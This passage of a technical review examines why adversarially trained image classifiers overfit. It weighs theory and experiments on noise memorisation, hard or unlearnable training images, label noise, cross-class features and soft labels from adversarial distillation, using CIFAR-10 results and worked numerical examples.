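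Suppose that $q=3$ and the attack halves the signal. The signal's contribution to the score then falls to $(1/2)^3$, or an eighth, of its original value, for example from 4 to 0.5. This raises the model's logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, from 0.02 to 0.47. The network can remove nearly all of this loss on a training image by memorising its noise. The table uses 3.5 for the memorised noise's contribution to the score. A new image contains different noise, to which the filters respond weakly and at random, and in this example it contributes −0.8.

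| Image | Signal | Noise | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, unaltered | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 0.001 |
| Training image, attacked | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.02 |
| New image, unaltered | 4 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| New image, attacked | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.85 |

Only the attacked new image gets a negative score, so it is misclassified. The network could have avoided this mistake by doubling every filter's match with the signal. $U$ would then be eight times larger, and the signal would contribute 4 to every image's score even under attack. This model therefore has a robust solution that needs no more parameters than the memorising one.

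### Why training turns from signal to noise

Li and Li explain why gradient descent memorises the noise anyway. They divide training into three phases:

1. The signal grows. All $N$ training images share it, so their gradients reinforce each other. With $q=3$, the growth per step is proportional to the square of the current match, so it starts slowly and accelerates until the network classifies unaltered images correctly.
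2. The signal stalls. Unaltered images now have a low loss and add little to the gradient. Attacked images still have a high loss, but the attack has shrunk the signal in them, and their effect on $U$ is proportional to $(\alpha-\delta)^3$.
3. The noise grows. The attack leaves it at full strength, so the filters keep moving towards the noise in each training image. This is slow because only one image contributes to each noise pattern, which divides the rate by $N$.

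For $q=3$, their estimates imply that memorising the noise takes about $N\big(\alpha/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)\big)^3$ times as many steps as learning the signal, up to a constant. The fraction in brackets is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. Doubling the number of training images, $N$, therefore doubles the time memorisation takes but does not prevent it.

The theorem applies after a number of training steps polynomial in $d$. With high probability, the network's error on unaltered new images and its robust error on training images both approach zero as $d$ grows, but its robust error on new images is at least about one half. This is because the attack leaves almost no signal, so the random sign of the noise term determines the predicted class.

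Several assumptions are necessary. The signal must be longer than a typical noise patch, or the network might not generalise even to unaltered images. The number of filters must grow in proportion to the number of training images. The attack must also leave at most about $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal. For a patch of 100 numbers, that is about a tenth, so this attack is much more severe than the halving in the example.

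The attack in the model is also too weak in one respect, because it cannot change the noise, whereas PGD on CIFAR-10 can erase faint specks. The theorem covers only the end of training, so it explains a large gap between training and test robustness but not why robust test accuracy first rises and then falls.

Li and Li simulated the model with 20 training images of two patches each, and the three phases appeared as predicted. The network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, 98.5% on unaltered new images and 17.5% on attacked new ones. But they set both the signal's length and the attack budget to 10, so the attacker could remove the signal completely, and no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on attacked new images. The simulation confirms that the network memorises its training images, but the network's accuracy on attacked new images would have been poor even without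 memorisation.

Li and Li trained wide residual networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy on the training images rose with width, from 64.2% for the narrowest network to 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6% for the others. Wider networks can evidently fit more attacked images, but the experiment does not show that they do so by memorising noise. The robust generalisation gap eventually narrowed as the networks grew, which would be surprising if the extra width only helped them memorise.

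### Random labels

A network can fit randomly labelled images only by memorising them, because nothing in an image predicts a random label. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained a wide residual network with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES, using a budget of 8/255 and a 10-step attack.

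PGD adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images with the true labels. TRADES also did so with random labels, which PGD adversarial training failed to fit. The table shows the results for TRADES in percent, without regularisation and with weight decay combined with random cropping and flipping.

| Labels | Regularisation | Robust, training images | Unaltered test images | Robust, test images | Gap |
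|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 99.65 | 77.53 | 37.47 | 62.18 |
| True | Yes | 97.28 | 84.26 | 49.16 | 48.12 |
| Random | No | 99.55 | 9.79 | 0.15 | 99.40 |
| Random | Yes | 69.62 | 9.67 | 0.24 | 69.38 |

The third row shows that a network of ordinary size can memorise tens of thousands of attacked images, so high robust accuracy on training images is not evidence that a network has learned anything about the classes.

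In experiments by Dong and colleagues, weight decay and augmentation together lowered robust training accuracy by 30 points with random labels but by only about 2 with true ones. With true labels, they also reduced the gap between robust training and test accuracy by 14 points. Longer training might have recovered some of the 30 points, but regularisation still seems to hinder memorisation much more than it hinders learning patterns that many images share. Dong and colleagues instead conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect the ability to memorise random labels.

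PGD adversarial training failed because of optimisation, not a lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to sudden jumps in the gradient when a different perturbation becomes the worst one, and they prove a bound on these jumps. Suppose the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the image. Between two nearly identical sets of weights, the gradient of the attacked loss can then differ by up to $2\varepsilon K$ more than the gradient of the ordinary loss does. TRADES is more stable because its loss includes a term for the unaltered images. In its first 25 epochs on random labels, accuracy on unaltered training images began to rise while robust accuracy did not.

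To test this explanation, they trained on a weighted mixture of the losses on ordinary and attacked images, gradually shifting all the weight to the attacked images. PGD adversarial training then fit the random labels. Larger networks, other optimisers and a one-step attack had not helped. A perturbation budget of 1/255 had helped, but training failed at budgets of 2/255 and above.

In further runs, they randomised only a share of the labels. The gap grew steadily with that share, and accuracy on the test images peaked before the network fitted the wrong labels. In the patch model, too, the network learns shared patterns before it memorises individual images.

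### What random labels show about complexity measures

A complexity measure gives each trained network a number, and a lower number should mean a smaller gap. Networks with random labels are a severe test of such measures because their gaps are enormous. Dong and colleagues tried four:

- the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how much the network can stretch a small change in the image;
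- the sum of the absolute values of the weights;
- the curvature of the loss with respect to the image;
- the flatness of the loss with respect to the weights.

They divided both norms by the network's margin so that rescaling its outputs would not change the result. Even so, some networks trained on random labels had lower norms or lower curvature than those trained on true labels. Only flatness with respect to the weights followed the gap fairly well.

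The poor result for curvature matters for gradient penalties because their guarantee depends on low curvature around the training images. A network can have a smooth loss surface there without having learned anything else. The spectral norm results are also a reason for caution about theories that link smoothness to robustness on new images.

### Hard training images

If networks learn shared patterns first, the images they fit last should be those that the shared patterns describe badly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested whether fitting these images causes robust overfitting. Their measure of difficulty starts with $\bar L(x)$, the loss on the attacked version of image $x$, averaged over all epochs. The difficulty of $x$ is its rank among the training images:

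$$d(x) = P\big(\bar L(x) > \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a training image drawn at random, so a difficulty of 0.9 means the image is harder than 90% of the others. The ranking hardly depends on the network. On average, an image's difficulty differed by less than 0.04 between a ResNet-18 and a much larger wide residual network, while two unrelated rankings would differ by about a third. The easiest airplanes look alike. The hardest images show unusual views, and some are ambiguous or have the wrong label.

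Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or the 10,000 hardest images, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD adversarial training at 8/255, the random images led to the usual robust overfitting, but with the easiest images, robust test error stayed level until the end. The network trained on the hardest images did little better than guessing on attacked test images, and neither longer training nor another optimiser helped. When trained without attacks, a network given the hardest images still classified a fair share of test images correctly.

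However, a network trained only on hard images, such as unusual or mislabelled airplanes, may do badly on typical ones even if those hard images would do no harm in a complete training set. The more relevant experiment used all 50,000 images and tracked the loss in ten groups of increasing difficulty. The loss fell fastest in the easiest group early in training and in the harder groups late in training, when robust test error was rising. This timing is consistent with the idea that fitting the harder images caused the rise in error, but does not prove it.

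### The linear result

Liu and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a linear classifier. The data follow a Gaussian model like that of Schmidt and colleagues, but with $K$ components of different difficulty. In component $k$, the class means are $+r_k\eta$ and $-r_k\eta$, where $\eta$ is a unit vector, and the noise has standard deviation 1. A smaller $r_k$ puts the classes closer together, which makes the component's examples harder to classify.

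Adversarial training with an L2 budget converges to the classifier with the largest margin, which depends only on the training images nearest to the boundary. If all the training images come from component $l$, the robust error on the whole distribution is

$$R(r_l,\varepsilon) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\, g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of component $k$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. The function $g$ measures how well the classifier has found the direction $\eta$, and it increases with $r_l$. Training on easier images therefore gives a lower robust error.

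For example, let the test images come from a component with $r_k=3$, and let $g$ be 0.9 after training on easy images and 0.6 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are $\Phi(2.7)=0.3\%$ and $\Phi(1.8)=3.6\%$, a difference of about 3 points. With a budget of 1, they are $\Phi(1.7)=4.5\%$ and $\Phi(0.8)=21.2\%$, a difference of almost 17 points. The choice of training images therefore matters more under attack. Liu and colleagues state that the difference keeps growing with the budget, but by their formula it peaks at a budget of 2.25 in this example. Beyond that, both classifiers fail on so many images that the difference shrinks.

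The result holds only when each image contains far more numbers than the training set has images. With $m$ numbers per image and $n$ training images, the proof requires $m > 10\,n\log n + n - 1$. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the training set can have at most about 70 images.

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues extended Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness to attacked images. The minimum Lipschitz constant a network needs to fit the images is larger when the labels are noisier or the attack budget is larger. They also estimated an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of their ResNet-18 networks at a budget of 8/255. It was about 150,000 after training on the easiest images, 940,000 on random ones and 5.7 million on the hardest. This order agrees with the theorem, but the true constants remain unknown because the experiment estimated only an upper limit, while the theorem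 gives a lower one.

### Label noise in attacked images

Dong and colleagues offer another reason why fitting hard images is harmful. Adversarial training usually teaches the network to give the true class a probability of 100%, even on the attacked image. This may be reasonable for a typical photograph of a cat, but if the cat looks rather like a dog, an attack can remove most of the evidence that it is a cat, and the network should then be less certain. They regard these 100% labels as a form of label noise, and argue that robust overfitting begins when the network memorises them.

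They give two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting does not occur when the perturbation budget is small, and a small perturbation should leave most labels appropriate. Second, two networks trained from different random seeds largely agreed on which images were hard. Kendall's rank correlation between their losses was 0.85, which means the networks ordered about 92% of image pairs the same way.

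Both findings fit the label-noise view, but they also fit other explanations. A smaller budget leaves more signal in the patch model, so there is less loss left to remove by memorising noise. The agreement between networks shows that difficulty is a property of the image, but a correctly labelled cat in an odd pose would also be hard for both.

Dong and colleagues use "noise" to mean that the model is trained to be too certain of the labelled class, which softer labels can reduce. They do not claim that the labels in the data set are wrong. The classes in CIFAR-10 lie more than two perturbation budgets apart, so the labelled class remains correct under attack.

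### Features that are robust only on training images

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute the late decline to "non-effective features", which resist the attack on the training images but not on the test images. Suppose the horizon behind the ships in the training photographs has a contrast of 20 brightness levels. An attacker who shifts each side by 8 levels leaves a contrast of 4, so the network can still rely on the horizon. If the contrast in new photographs is typically 10, the same attack changes it to −6, and the horizon becomes evidence against a ship.

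Unlike a noise feature, a non-effective feature may still help to classify unaltered new images. Yu and colleagues argue that non-effective features increase in number as training goes on. The network's loss falls much further on the training images than on the test images, so more features become robust on the training images only.

Yu and colleagues' main experiment separated the effect of the images from the effect of the perturbations. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until epoch 100, just before robust overfitting begins, and then continued training in three ways. They left one run unchanged, removed all images whose loss under attack was below 1.5 from another, and kept those images but stopped attacking them in the third. Removing the images greatly reduced robust overfitting, while removing only the perturbations left it severe. They infer that the cause lies in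 the images themselves.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because training on unattacked images does less to keep a network robust, and that alone could lower its robust accuracy. A related experiment, which varied the budget for the low-loss images only and tested every network at 8/255, supports this suspicion. Accuracies are in percent and declines in percentage points.

| Budget for low-loss images | Unaltered test images, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint | Decline |
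|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.57 | 45.17 | 36.61 | 8.56 |
| 8/255 | 81.92 | 47.74 | 41.42 | 6.32 |
| 16/255 | 77.48 | 49.11 | 46.24 | 2.87 |
| 24/255 | 74.24 | 46.86 | 44.63 | 2.23 |

With a budget of zero, final accuracy on unaltered test images was 86.7%, higher than with the usual budget, but robust accuracy was almost 5 points lower. This looks like a drift towards ordinary training. Larger budgets reduced the decline, which would happen if they destroyed features that were robust only on the training images. But larger budgets also make the training images harder to fit in general, so the table does not establish that non-effective features caused the decline.

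In another series of experiments, Yu and colleagues used augmentation to limit the share of low-loss images in each batch. The strictest limit raised the best robust accuracy from 52.2% to 56.0% under 20-step PGD but lowered it from 47.8% to 45.2% under AutoAttack. A smaller decline under one attack therefore does not always mean that a model is more robust.

### Removing hard or noisy images

If memorised images cause the whole gap, a network trained without them should be about as robust on test images as on training images. Dong and colleagues tested a filter called Co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects the images the other trains on. They compared it with a method that keeps every image but discourages overconfident predictions. The table shows robust test accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, in percent, with declines in percentage points.

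| Training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| With Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| With all images and less confident predictions | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

Filtering improved the last checkpoint by 6.7 points but the best one by only 1.9. Under 10 steps of PGD, it lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 52.6% to 51.3%. Filtering therefore helped mostly by protecting against the late decline, which early stopping also does. Even with these methods, the networks misclassified about half of the attacked test images.

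Liu and colleagues found that hard images can still improve robust test accuracy if training stops early. They trained on the easiest 10,000 images and then on larger sets, up to all 50,000, and accuracy improved as harder images were added. Discarding hard images therefore reduces robust overfitting but also removes useful training data. Giving them less weight worked better. In a fast form of adversarial training with a wide residual network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5% to 46.2%.

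The results seem to conflict over which images cause robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues avoided it by training on easy images, while Yu and colleagues reduced it by removing images with a low loss, which are usually the easy ones. Part of the conflict may come from the definitions, because difficulty is averaged over the whole of training, while a hard image can have a low loss once the network has memorised it. The loss threshold of 1.5 is also high enough to cover every attacked image whose true class gets a probability above about 22%. If the program applies that threshold throughout the later epochs, it drops each image, easy or hard, before the network can fit it closely. Both experiments would then prevent the network from closely fitting individual images.

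Yu and colleagues also point to two published methods that reweight training images in opposite directions, yet both appear to reduce robust overfitting. One of them, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, gives more weight to images that PGD defeats quickly. Liu and colleagues note that an attack adapted to this method later broke much of its apparent robustness, so its success is poor evidence that giving hard images more weight helps.

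These experiments change which images the network fits, or how closely, and the resulting test accuracy is only indirect evidence of what it memorised. None of them identifies noise features in CIFAR-10 photographs. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a more direct method. It adds an extra output to an ordinary classifier and trains that output to predict a fixed random label for each training image from the network's internal features. The extra output can predict these labels only if the features identify individual images. If its accuracy were much higher at the last checkpoint of adversarial training than at the best one, that would be direct evidence that memorisation accompanies the late decline.

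## Learning too few robust features

A network needs to memorise the noise in a training image only if it lacks robust features that fit the image under attack. Such features also work on new images, so a shortage of them may explain part of the robust generalisation gap. The network may never learn enough robust features during adversarial training, or it may learn them and later lose some.

### What adversarial training does to features

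Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse a model in which each image combines only a few patterns from a dictionary of $d$, each with a positive or negative strength. The sign of a weighted sum of these strengths determines the class. They prove that when a two-layer network trains on unaltered images, many of its neurons end up with one dominant pattern each, plus a tiny amount of almost every other pattern. They call this extra part a dense mixture.

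Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 patterns and an image contains 25 of them, each with a strength of +0.2 or −0.2. The sum of these strengths is then typically about 1 in size. Each neuron responds to its own pattern with weight 1 and to every other pattern with weight 0.005, and the network ignores neurons that respond only weakly. On the unaltered image, the other patterns change each neuron's response by about 0.005, which is small compared with 0.2. An attacker then shifts all 10,000 strengths by 0.001 against the correct class, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1. The shifts in the other patterns change each neuron's response by about 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.05. Together, the 25 active neurons change the score by about 1.25, enough to reverse it. If each neuron responded only to its own pattern, the same attack would change the score by 0.025.

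Gradient descent adds the mixtures because the sum of all the patterns agrees with the label on average. The theorem proves that this happens even with infinitely many training images. Adversarial training that starts from this network removes the mixtures and leaves the dominant patterns almost unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training mostly purifies a small part of each existing feature, rather than learning new robust features or removing non-robust ones. They found similar behaviour in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, where most neurons kept nearly the same weights. In a ResNet-34, this small change raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%.

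Li and Li (2024), who also developed the patch model of noise memorisation, start from random weights instead in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. In their model, each class has a robust feature that is strong but appears in few patches of an image, and a non-robust feature that is weak but appears in many. In their simulation, one patch contains the robust feature at strength 2, and 15 patches contain the non-robust feature at strength 1. Early in training, a feature's growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is $2^3 = 8$ for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. Ordinary training therefore learns the non-robust feature first and fits the images with it, which leaves little training signal for learning the robust one.

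With the simulation's budget of 1.2, an attacker can erase the non-robust feature but can only reduce the robust one from 2 to 0.8. Adversarial training also begins by learning the non-robust feature, but once the network relies on it, the attack removes it from the training images and it stops growing. The robust feature keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, robust test accuracy stayed at zero until about step 150 of 1,000 and then rose.

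On CIFAR-10, Li and Li tested a wide residual network on two sets of rebuilt images, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. The sets were made much as Ilyas and colleagues had made their robust dataset. Adversarial training strengthened the learning of robust features and held back that of non-robust ones. This seems to contradict the claim that adversarial training learns no new robust features, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's model ordinary training has already learned the useful patterns, whereas in Li and Li's it has barely learned them.

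Both proofs assume plenty of training images and a two-layer network that can represent every pattern it needs. Their adversarial training can use a one-step attack. Under these conditions, adversarial training reaches almost perfect robust accuracy on new images, so neither theorem can explain the gap on CIFAR-10. The gap must come from something the theoretical models leave out, and one candidate is a robust feature that the network drops or cannot represent.

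### Features that several classes share

Wheels appear on both automobiles and trucks, so they help a network separate these two classes from the other eight, but not from each other. Wei and colleagues call such patterns cross-class features, and argue that robust overfitting begins when a network stops using them.

To measure their use, Wei and colleagues look at the last layer of the network, which turns a list of feature values $g(x)$ into a score, or logit, for each class. The score for class $i$ is

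$$f(x)_i = \sum_j g(x)_j\,W_{ij}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects feature $j$ to class $i$. The attribution vector $A_i(x)$ lists the separate terms of this sum, so its $j$-th entry is the amount that feature $j$ contributes to the score. Wei and colleagues attack every test image of class $i$ and average the attribution vectors to get one vector $A_i$ for the class. They then compare each pair of classes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

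$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}$$

For example, suppose wheels contribute 3 to both the automobile and truck scores, a curved roof contributes 4 to the automobile score, and a cargo bed contributes 4 to the truck score. The vectors are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), and their cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. If the contribution of the wheels falls to 1 in both classes, the cosine drops to 1/17, or about 0.06.

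The class attribution similarity, or CAS, is the sum of all positive off-diagonal entries of this matrix. With ten classes, the matrix has 90 off-diagonal entries, so CAS can't exceed 90. The table shows CAS for three training budgets, along with robust test accuracy at epoch 10 and at the last checkpoint.

| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
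|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 28.1% |

At 8/255, CAS fell by almost two thirds between the best checkpoint at epoch 108 and the end of training at epoch 200. The average similarity between two classes fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is slight, the similarities hardly changed. Wei and colleagues found the same late drop on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under an L2 budget, and in a small vision transformer. A network that had catastrophically overfitted had a CAS of only 2.1.

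The drop may come from the usual labels, which give every wrong class a probability of zero. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$, where $p_k$ is the network's probability for that class and $q_k$ is the label's. Suppose the network gives an attacked photograph of a car a 75% probability of being an automobile and 20% of being a truck. Since the label's probability for a truck is zero, each training step lowers the truck score, which it can do by weakening the connection between wheels and trucks. Early in training, the wheel feature still reduces the loss overall because it helps separate cars from animals. Later, when most of the remaining loss comes from similar classes, dropping this shared feature reduces the loss further.

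Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score. In the maps for one photograph of a car, the best checkpoint responded to the whole vehicle, including its wheels, but the last checkpoint responded mainly to the roof and misclassified the attacked image. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that many features are harder to interpret.

CAS alone does not determine robust accuracy. In all three rows of the table, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than the epoch 10 checkpoint but a higher robust accuracy. At 8/255, its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher, although its CAS is about half as large. The last checkpoint must have gained something that more than made up for the loss of shared features.

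The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Wei and colleagues compute CAS on attacked test images, and a successful attack changes the features in those images. A network that loses robustness for some other reason might therefore show a lower CAS. A more direct test would force a network to keep its shared features late in training, without changing the labels or images, and check whether its robustness still declined. The experiments compare checkpoints and training methods, so they show only that shared features and robustness usually decline together.

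### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a small mathematical model. It has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. When a feature is present, its value has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Otherwise it is zero. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the class-specific features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Its loss is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class, after the worst allowed attack.

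Averaged over all images, and with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ on the weights, the loss is

$$(2\varepsilon-\mu)\,w_1+\Big(2\varepsilon-\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)w_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(w_1^2+w_2^2\big)$$

The term $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ makes shared features more expensive. Each of the two wrong classes shares a different feature with the correct class, and the loss counts whichever wrong class happens to score higher. On average, the larger of two random values lies above their mean by $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

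$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt\pi}{\lambda}\Big)$$

With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, a budget of 0.2 gives a class-specific weight of 0.60 and a shared weight of 0.32. At a budget of 0.4, the class-specific weight falls to 0.20 and the shared weight to zero. The loss leads the classifier to discard shared features that would still improve its robust accuracy. Under attack at this budget, the correct class beats a given wrong class about 66% of the time with class-specific features alone, and about 71% of the time with equal weights on both types of feature.

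Softer labels help in this model. Wei and colleagues add a term that spreads a share $\beta$ of the target over the wrong classes, and the shared weight becomes

$$w_2=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\mu-(1-\beta)\big(2\varepsilon+\sigma/\sqrt\pi\big)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a budget of 0.4, this is 0.03 instead of zero. However, the loss almost guarantees this result, because the added term rewards higher scores for the wrong classes, and shared features produce those scores.

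The model also averages its loss over the whole distribution rather than a training set, and its solution does not change with time. It shows that a training objective can undervalue shared features, which would make a classifier less robust on both training and test images. It does not explain why a real network first learns these features and then drops them, or why robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images.

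### Training images that every network gets wrong

A network may also lack a robust feature because it is too small to represent it. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for training images that this might affect. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each. The methods were plain adversarial training, TRADES and four versions of adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the predictions of a robust teacher network. They attacked each network's best checkpoint with 10-step PGD on all 50,000 training images.

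Lee and Chung call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. The last two columns of the table give the number of images misclassified by all ten networks trained with a single method. The teacher in the last column is a WideResNet-34-10 from a paper by Chen and Lee.

| Architecture | All 60 wrong | All 60 correct | All 10 wrong, plain adversarial training | All 10 wrong, Chen and Lee's teacher |
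|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

If the networks made their mistakes independently, almost no image would fool all 60. The overlap therefore shows that some images are consistently hard for a given architecture. (The figures of 1,559 and 16,397 also appear for the WideResNet-34-10 in Lee and Chung's CIFAR-100 results, so one pair may be a copying error. The similar figures for the WideResNet-28-10 suggest that the trend does not depend on it.)

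The number of unlearnable images also grows with the budget. For the ResNet-18, it was 38 at 2/255, 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Most of the images that are unlearnable at the larger budgets therefore have features that the network can use against a weaker attack.

Lee and Chung reconstructed attacked images from the ResNet-18's activations to see what it had extracted from them. Their method was similar to that of Ilyas and colleagues, but started from random pixels. The reconstructions showed clear shapes for learnable images, but noise and distorted fragments for unlearnable ones. This suggests that the network has no useful robust feature for unlearnable images, though a poor reconstruction would be expected for any image that the network misclassifies.

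Lee and Chung take the smaller counts for larger architectures as evidence that capacity limits which robust features a network can represent. Mądry and colleagues had also found that small networks could not be trained against strong attacks. But the counts come from training images, and even at its best checkpoint, a larger network can classify more of them correctly by memorising their noise.

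The last two columns of the table give some reason to suspect this. From the smallest architecture to the largest, the count fell by 81% with plain adversarial training, but by only 19% with Chen and Lee's teacher, whose soft labels discourage memorisation. If larger networks gained many more robust features, they might be expected to use them with this teacher too. However, they may have been able to represent the features but had no reason to learn them from the teacher's uncertain labels. Testing the networks on new images that resemble the unlearnable ones would help to separate the effects of capacity and memorisation.

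### From a missing feature to memorised noise

Lee and Chung's theorem connects a missing feature to memorised noise. Their patch model is like that of Li and Li, but has two robust features, $u$ and $v$. Most training images contain $u$, and a few contain only $v$. The other patches contain random noise. The proof constrains every weight of the student to have no component along $v$, so the student cannot detect that feature.

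The student learns $u$ early, and the images that contain it soon have a low loss. If every image contains $u$, little gradient remains, the student's response to noise stays as small as at the start, and its robust error on new images approaches zero. If even a few images contain only $v$, their loss remains high. The student cannot reduce this loss through the class signal, so it gradually fits the noise patches, and its robust error on new images rises to at least about one half.

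This error covers only new images that contain $u$, the feature the student did learn. Lee and Chung leave out new images with only $v$, because a student that has not learned $v$ cannot classify them. A few images that the network cannot fit properly can therefore reduce its robustness on ordinary ones. A test attack can add the memorised noise to an ordinary photograph of a frog, and the network then responds more strongly to the noise than to the frog.

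In Li and Li's patch model, the training attack cannot change the noise, but the test attack can change every patch, which makes it easier to do damage. PGD on CIFAR-10 changes the whole image during both training and testing, so training gives the network some protection against attacks that use noise. Li and Li's proof also requires the number of values in a patch to grow roughly with the square of the number of training images. With 50,000 images, a patch would need about 2.5 billion values, up to constants and logarithmic factors, while an entire CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

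Lee and Chung tested the prediction on real images by training ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 in which they replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. With plain adversarial training, robust test accuracy fell and the robust generalisation gap grew as the share of unlearnable images increased. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints because Lee and Chung changed the training set directly. However, each replacement removes a useful image as well as adding an unlearnable one, and both changes could lower robust test accuracy.

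A second experiment kept all the images and shuffled the labels of the unlearnable ones. Under plain adversarial training, the network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on these images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. When Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy was much worse. A ResNet-18 therefore seems to learn nothing useful from the correct labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images, about a tenth of the training set. Liu and colleagues found that harder images can improve an early-stopped network. The two findings are compatible because the harder groups in Liu and colleagues' work included many images that some networks can learn.

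The label experiment gives good evidence that the network fits these images by memorising them. It does not show that the images have robust features that the network cannot learn, as the theorem assumes. Some of the images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and then no network, however large, would have a suitable feature for them. The experiment also does not show that the network would avoid robust overfitting without these images, since it memorised them in both runs.

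Lee and Chung also tracked individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. With plain adversarial training, a ResNet-18 lost its robustness on 10.2% of the test images and gained it on 3.3%. At the last checkpoint, the network still classified more than 95% of the images where robustness was lost correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as the attack budget grew. It had kept enough class information to recognise the images but had a smaller margin against attack, as the theorem predicts. Another 52.1% of the test images failed under attack at both checkpoints. Neither dropping shared features late in training nor memorising noise after the best checkpoint can explain those failures.

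### Soft labels and the choice of teacher

A soft label spreads probability over several classes, for example 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% everything else, whereas an ordinary label gives the correct class 100%. In adversarial distillation, the teacher provides soft labels, and the student learns to match them on attacked images. At least in the basic versions of the method, training uses attacks computed from the student's weights.

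Soft labels could help in both of the ways described above. If the label for an attacked car gives trucks a probability of 20%, training stops lowering the truck score once the student's probability for trucks falls to 20%, so the student can keep using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. Wei and colleagues found little difference between the correlation matrices of the best and last checkpoints when they trained with distillation. This fits their explanation, but distillation also changes what the student memorises, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of shared features.

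Soft labels also reduce the pressure to memorise. In Lee and Chung's two-class model, let $s$ be the student's score in favour of the correct class and $p$ the teacher's probability for that class. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}-p$$

If the student can't detect the only class feature in an image, it starts with $s=0$, a probability of 50%. An uncertain teacher also gives 50%, so the derivative of the loss is zero and doesn't push the student to fit the noise. If the teacher gives 99.9%, the derivative is −0.499, almost the same as the −0.5 from an ordinary label. Training then pushes the student to raise its score, which it can do only by fitting the noise.

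In this model, the confident teacher harms the student, although it is the more capable of the two teachers. Its confidence is justified because it can detect a feature that the student cannot. Lee and Chung prove that a student of the confident teacher memorises noise while a student of the uncertain teacher is still robust.

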